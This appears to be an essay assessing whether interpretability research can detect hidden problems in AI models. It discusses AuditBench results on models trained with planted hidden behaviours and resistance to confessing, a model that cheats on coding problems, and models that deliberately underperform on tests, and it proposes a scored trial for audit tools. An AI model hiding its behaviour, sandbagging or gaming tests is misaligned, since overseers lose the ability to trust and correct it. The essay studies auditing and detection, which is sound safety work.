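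The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any was correct. Each combination of tool and target got 16 runs.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It treats the target as a plain text predictor instead of a chatbot, and a helper model writes many varied openings for the target to continue. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, the method gave no improvement. Better engineering of a simple method therefore added about 23 percentage points, so any comparison in which one side has worked harder on its tools could mislead.

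Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, with some exceptions. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditor's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, reached 14 in 16, and two of the improved prompting tools reached 15.

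On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool, the standard error is nearly 3 points even if the runs are independent, so there is no sign that any tool helped. Because prompting failed too, both the dead-end and young-science readings have to explain this result.

An auditor can also fail to use a clue that a tool has found. On the model that cheated on coding problems, the SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A stronger auditor might have used the clue. The SAEs came from a public collection that Goodfire released in January 2025, before these models existed, and AuditBench did not include NLAs. The result counts against the tools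 in the benchmark, but a defender of interpretability can reasonably ask for another test.

AuditBench also shows how narrowly a success can apply. Several tools that helped on the models trained with documents stopped helping when Sheshadri and colleagues changed only the training method. The main results concern one base model, though the team has also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B. Researchers who want their findings to outlast today's designs could try a tool, unchanged, on a network that isn't a transformer.

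Simple methods already seem to fail on some tasks. AuditBench cites an earlier game in which talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Such tasks are a better test of interpretability than classifying sentiment or detecting harmful requests, where simple baselines are already so accurate that interpretability has little room to improve on them.

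### What would convince a friendly critic

Evidence that basic findings led to practical methods would also favour patience. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives some examples, including the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it. According to Potts, this discovery led to better state-space models, a rival to transformers. These examples support the view that the science is young only if engineers would not have made the same improvements by trial and error, and they concern better models rather than safer ones.

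Potts admitted in August 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. He discussed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering after an update. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without any known help from interpretability. Few people in this dispute have said as clearly as Potts what would change their minds. He wrote that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it was going to work for safety.

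Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian come fairly close to the case he wanted, since nobody had planted the fault. But answering in the wrong language is hardly dangerous. A better case would be an unplanned dangerous behaviour that a tool flagged before anyone saw it in the model's outputs.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

Amodei set the best-known dated target in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was a goal rather than a forecast, but in the same essay he also made what he called a strong bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

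Scoring the goal requires defining its terms. "By 2027" could mean the first or last day of the year, and the last is more generous. For "model problems", the essay lists what an ideal "brain scan" would find, including tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. "Most" should mean more than half the kinds of problem on a list fixed in advance. "Reliably" might mean catching a problem in at least 90% of attempts while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models.

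The limit on false alarms matters because real problems may be rare. If 5 of 100 models have a serious problem, a scan that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce an average of 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how far away this standard is. To detect 8 of its 14 behaviours at least 90% of the time, a tool would need an average success rate of at least

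8 × 0.9 / 14 ≈ 51%

The five tools that used activations averaged 46.9% on the easiest models, so the best of them may have passed on those models. The average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's best people and tools would presumably do better than a small model with a limited budget, but the company would have to show this on models like these.

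Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so a second score should use real problems. Before each release in 2027, Anthropic could give an outside group a sealed list of the problems its interpretability tools had found. A year later, the group would count how many of the problems discovered since then were on the list. The count would miss problems that nobody discovers, but because the list was sealed, the company could not change its claims afterwards.

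Amodei's recent essays suggest that he does not think the work is finished. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing AI development and said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. He said that interpretability, among other things, would benefit from the time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, he still listed how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether they lose control of it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

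Missing the 2027 goal would be weak evidence of a dead end, because the goal was very ambitious and Amodei's own longer bet runs until 2035. Meeting it would be strong evidence against a dead end, since a dead-end approach would almost certainly fail. The longer bet is a better test of the science, but its result may arrive too late to inform decisions about AI safety, because Amodei also expected extremely capable AI as soon as 2026 or 2027.

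Other forecasts are harder to score. Lindsey gives a horizon of 6 to 18 months for his team's research, which ends in June 2028, but someone would have to say in advance what counts as an effect, such as a delayed release or a change in training that followed from an interpretability result. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao expects a lot more progress in the next few years and names a fully interpretable GPT-1 as a milestone, but gives no date. He could make this a test by choosing a year and the share of randomly picked parts of the model that researchers must be able to explain by then.

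### A fair trial

In one trial that both sides might accept, an outside group would train 200 models, half of them with a hidden behaviour. The group would use at least two model families and several training methods, including the combination on which every tool in AuditBench failed. An auditor would then say whether each model has a hidden behaviour and, if so, name it in a single guess.

Two copies of the same AI auditor examine every model. One, the baseline, may use anything except the model's internals, and the other has the same tools plus access to the internals. Sceptics build the baseline, defenders build the tools that read internals, and both get the same engineering time and computing power. Neither side sees the training data. Both get the same 20 practice models with the answers, and then they freeze their methods.

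As a control, a third auditor receives outputs from running the interpretability tools on a different model. If these help as much as the real outputs, the benefit comes from something other than what the tools reveal, such as encouragement to try more ideas. Any auditor that raises a false alarm on more than 5 of the 100 clean models fails.

Before the trial, defenders register a prediction that access to internals will lead to 20 more correct answers on the 100 models with a hidden behaviour. Sceptics predict no gain. If the gain is under 5, defenders concede that current tools add nothing useful to an audit. If it is 15 or more, sceptics concede that looking inside a model finds things that questioning it misses. Any result in between is inconclusive.

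Two hypothetical cases help show whether 100 models are enough. In the first, internals add nothing, and each auditor solves by luck an average of 12 models that the other misses. In the second, the true gain from internals is 20 models, with 25 solved only with internals and 5 only without them. The chances in each case are roughly as follows.

| True gain | Defenders concede | No verdict | Sceptics concede |
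|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

Either side would very rarely have to concede by mistake. But with only 25 such models and the same percentage thresholds, sceptics would wrongly concede about 8% of the time.

One trial can test only the tools entered in it. To find out whether the field is a dead end, the organisers would repeat the trial every year with new models and any tools researchers had invented since the last one. If three rounds of new tools all gained less than 5, that would be hard to explain as immaturity, especially if the tools had kept improving on their own measures.

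A win would also leave ambitious interpretability untested, because an auditor could win using NLAs and probes without anyone understanding how the model computes its answers. Another auditor should therefore get only descriptions of what the model represents, while the main auditor also gets circuits and other explanations of how it computes. Defenders of full understanding would have to predict how much those explanations help. Gao could fairly decline this test for now, since his most readable networks are small ones trained from scratch. He would then need to make a different prediction, perhaps about what those networks do after a change nobody has tried.

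### Who sets the date

Any stopping date is somewhat arbitrary, as Feyerabend pointed out, but someone still has to decide when to move funding elsewhere. Researchers know best which milestones would be informative, but they also have the most to lose from a strict one. Company leaders may want a quick answer because they need to release a model, or a favourable one because they have promised that interpretability will make the model safe.

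It seems best to divide the trial among several groups. Researchers write down the result they expect, their critics choose the baseline, and the funder sets the review date before the trial begins. An outside group keeps the answers and scores the results. Amodei has proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and in November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some. Such evaluators could run the trial on real models as well as planted cases. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, but it should not judge the trial because it sells interpretability.

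The date should also depend on what the work is for. A company that wants to rely on interpretability for a 2028 model release needs a verdict before then, and has to use something else if the tools aren't ready. A university group that wants to know how networks work can wait much longer and costs much less. A funder can stop paying for one method without closing the field, and resume funding it if an outsider using the old code wins a later round.
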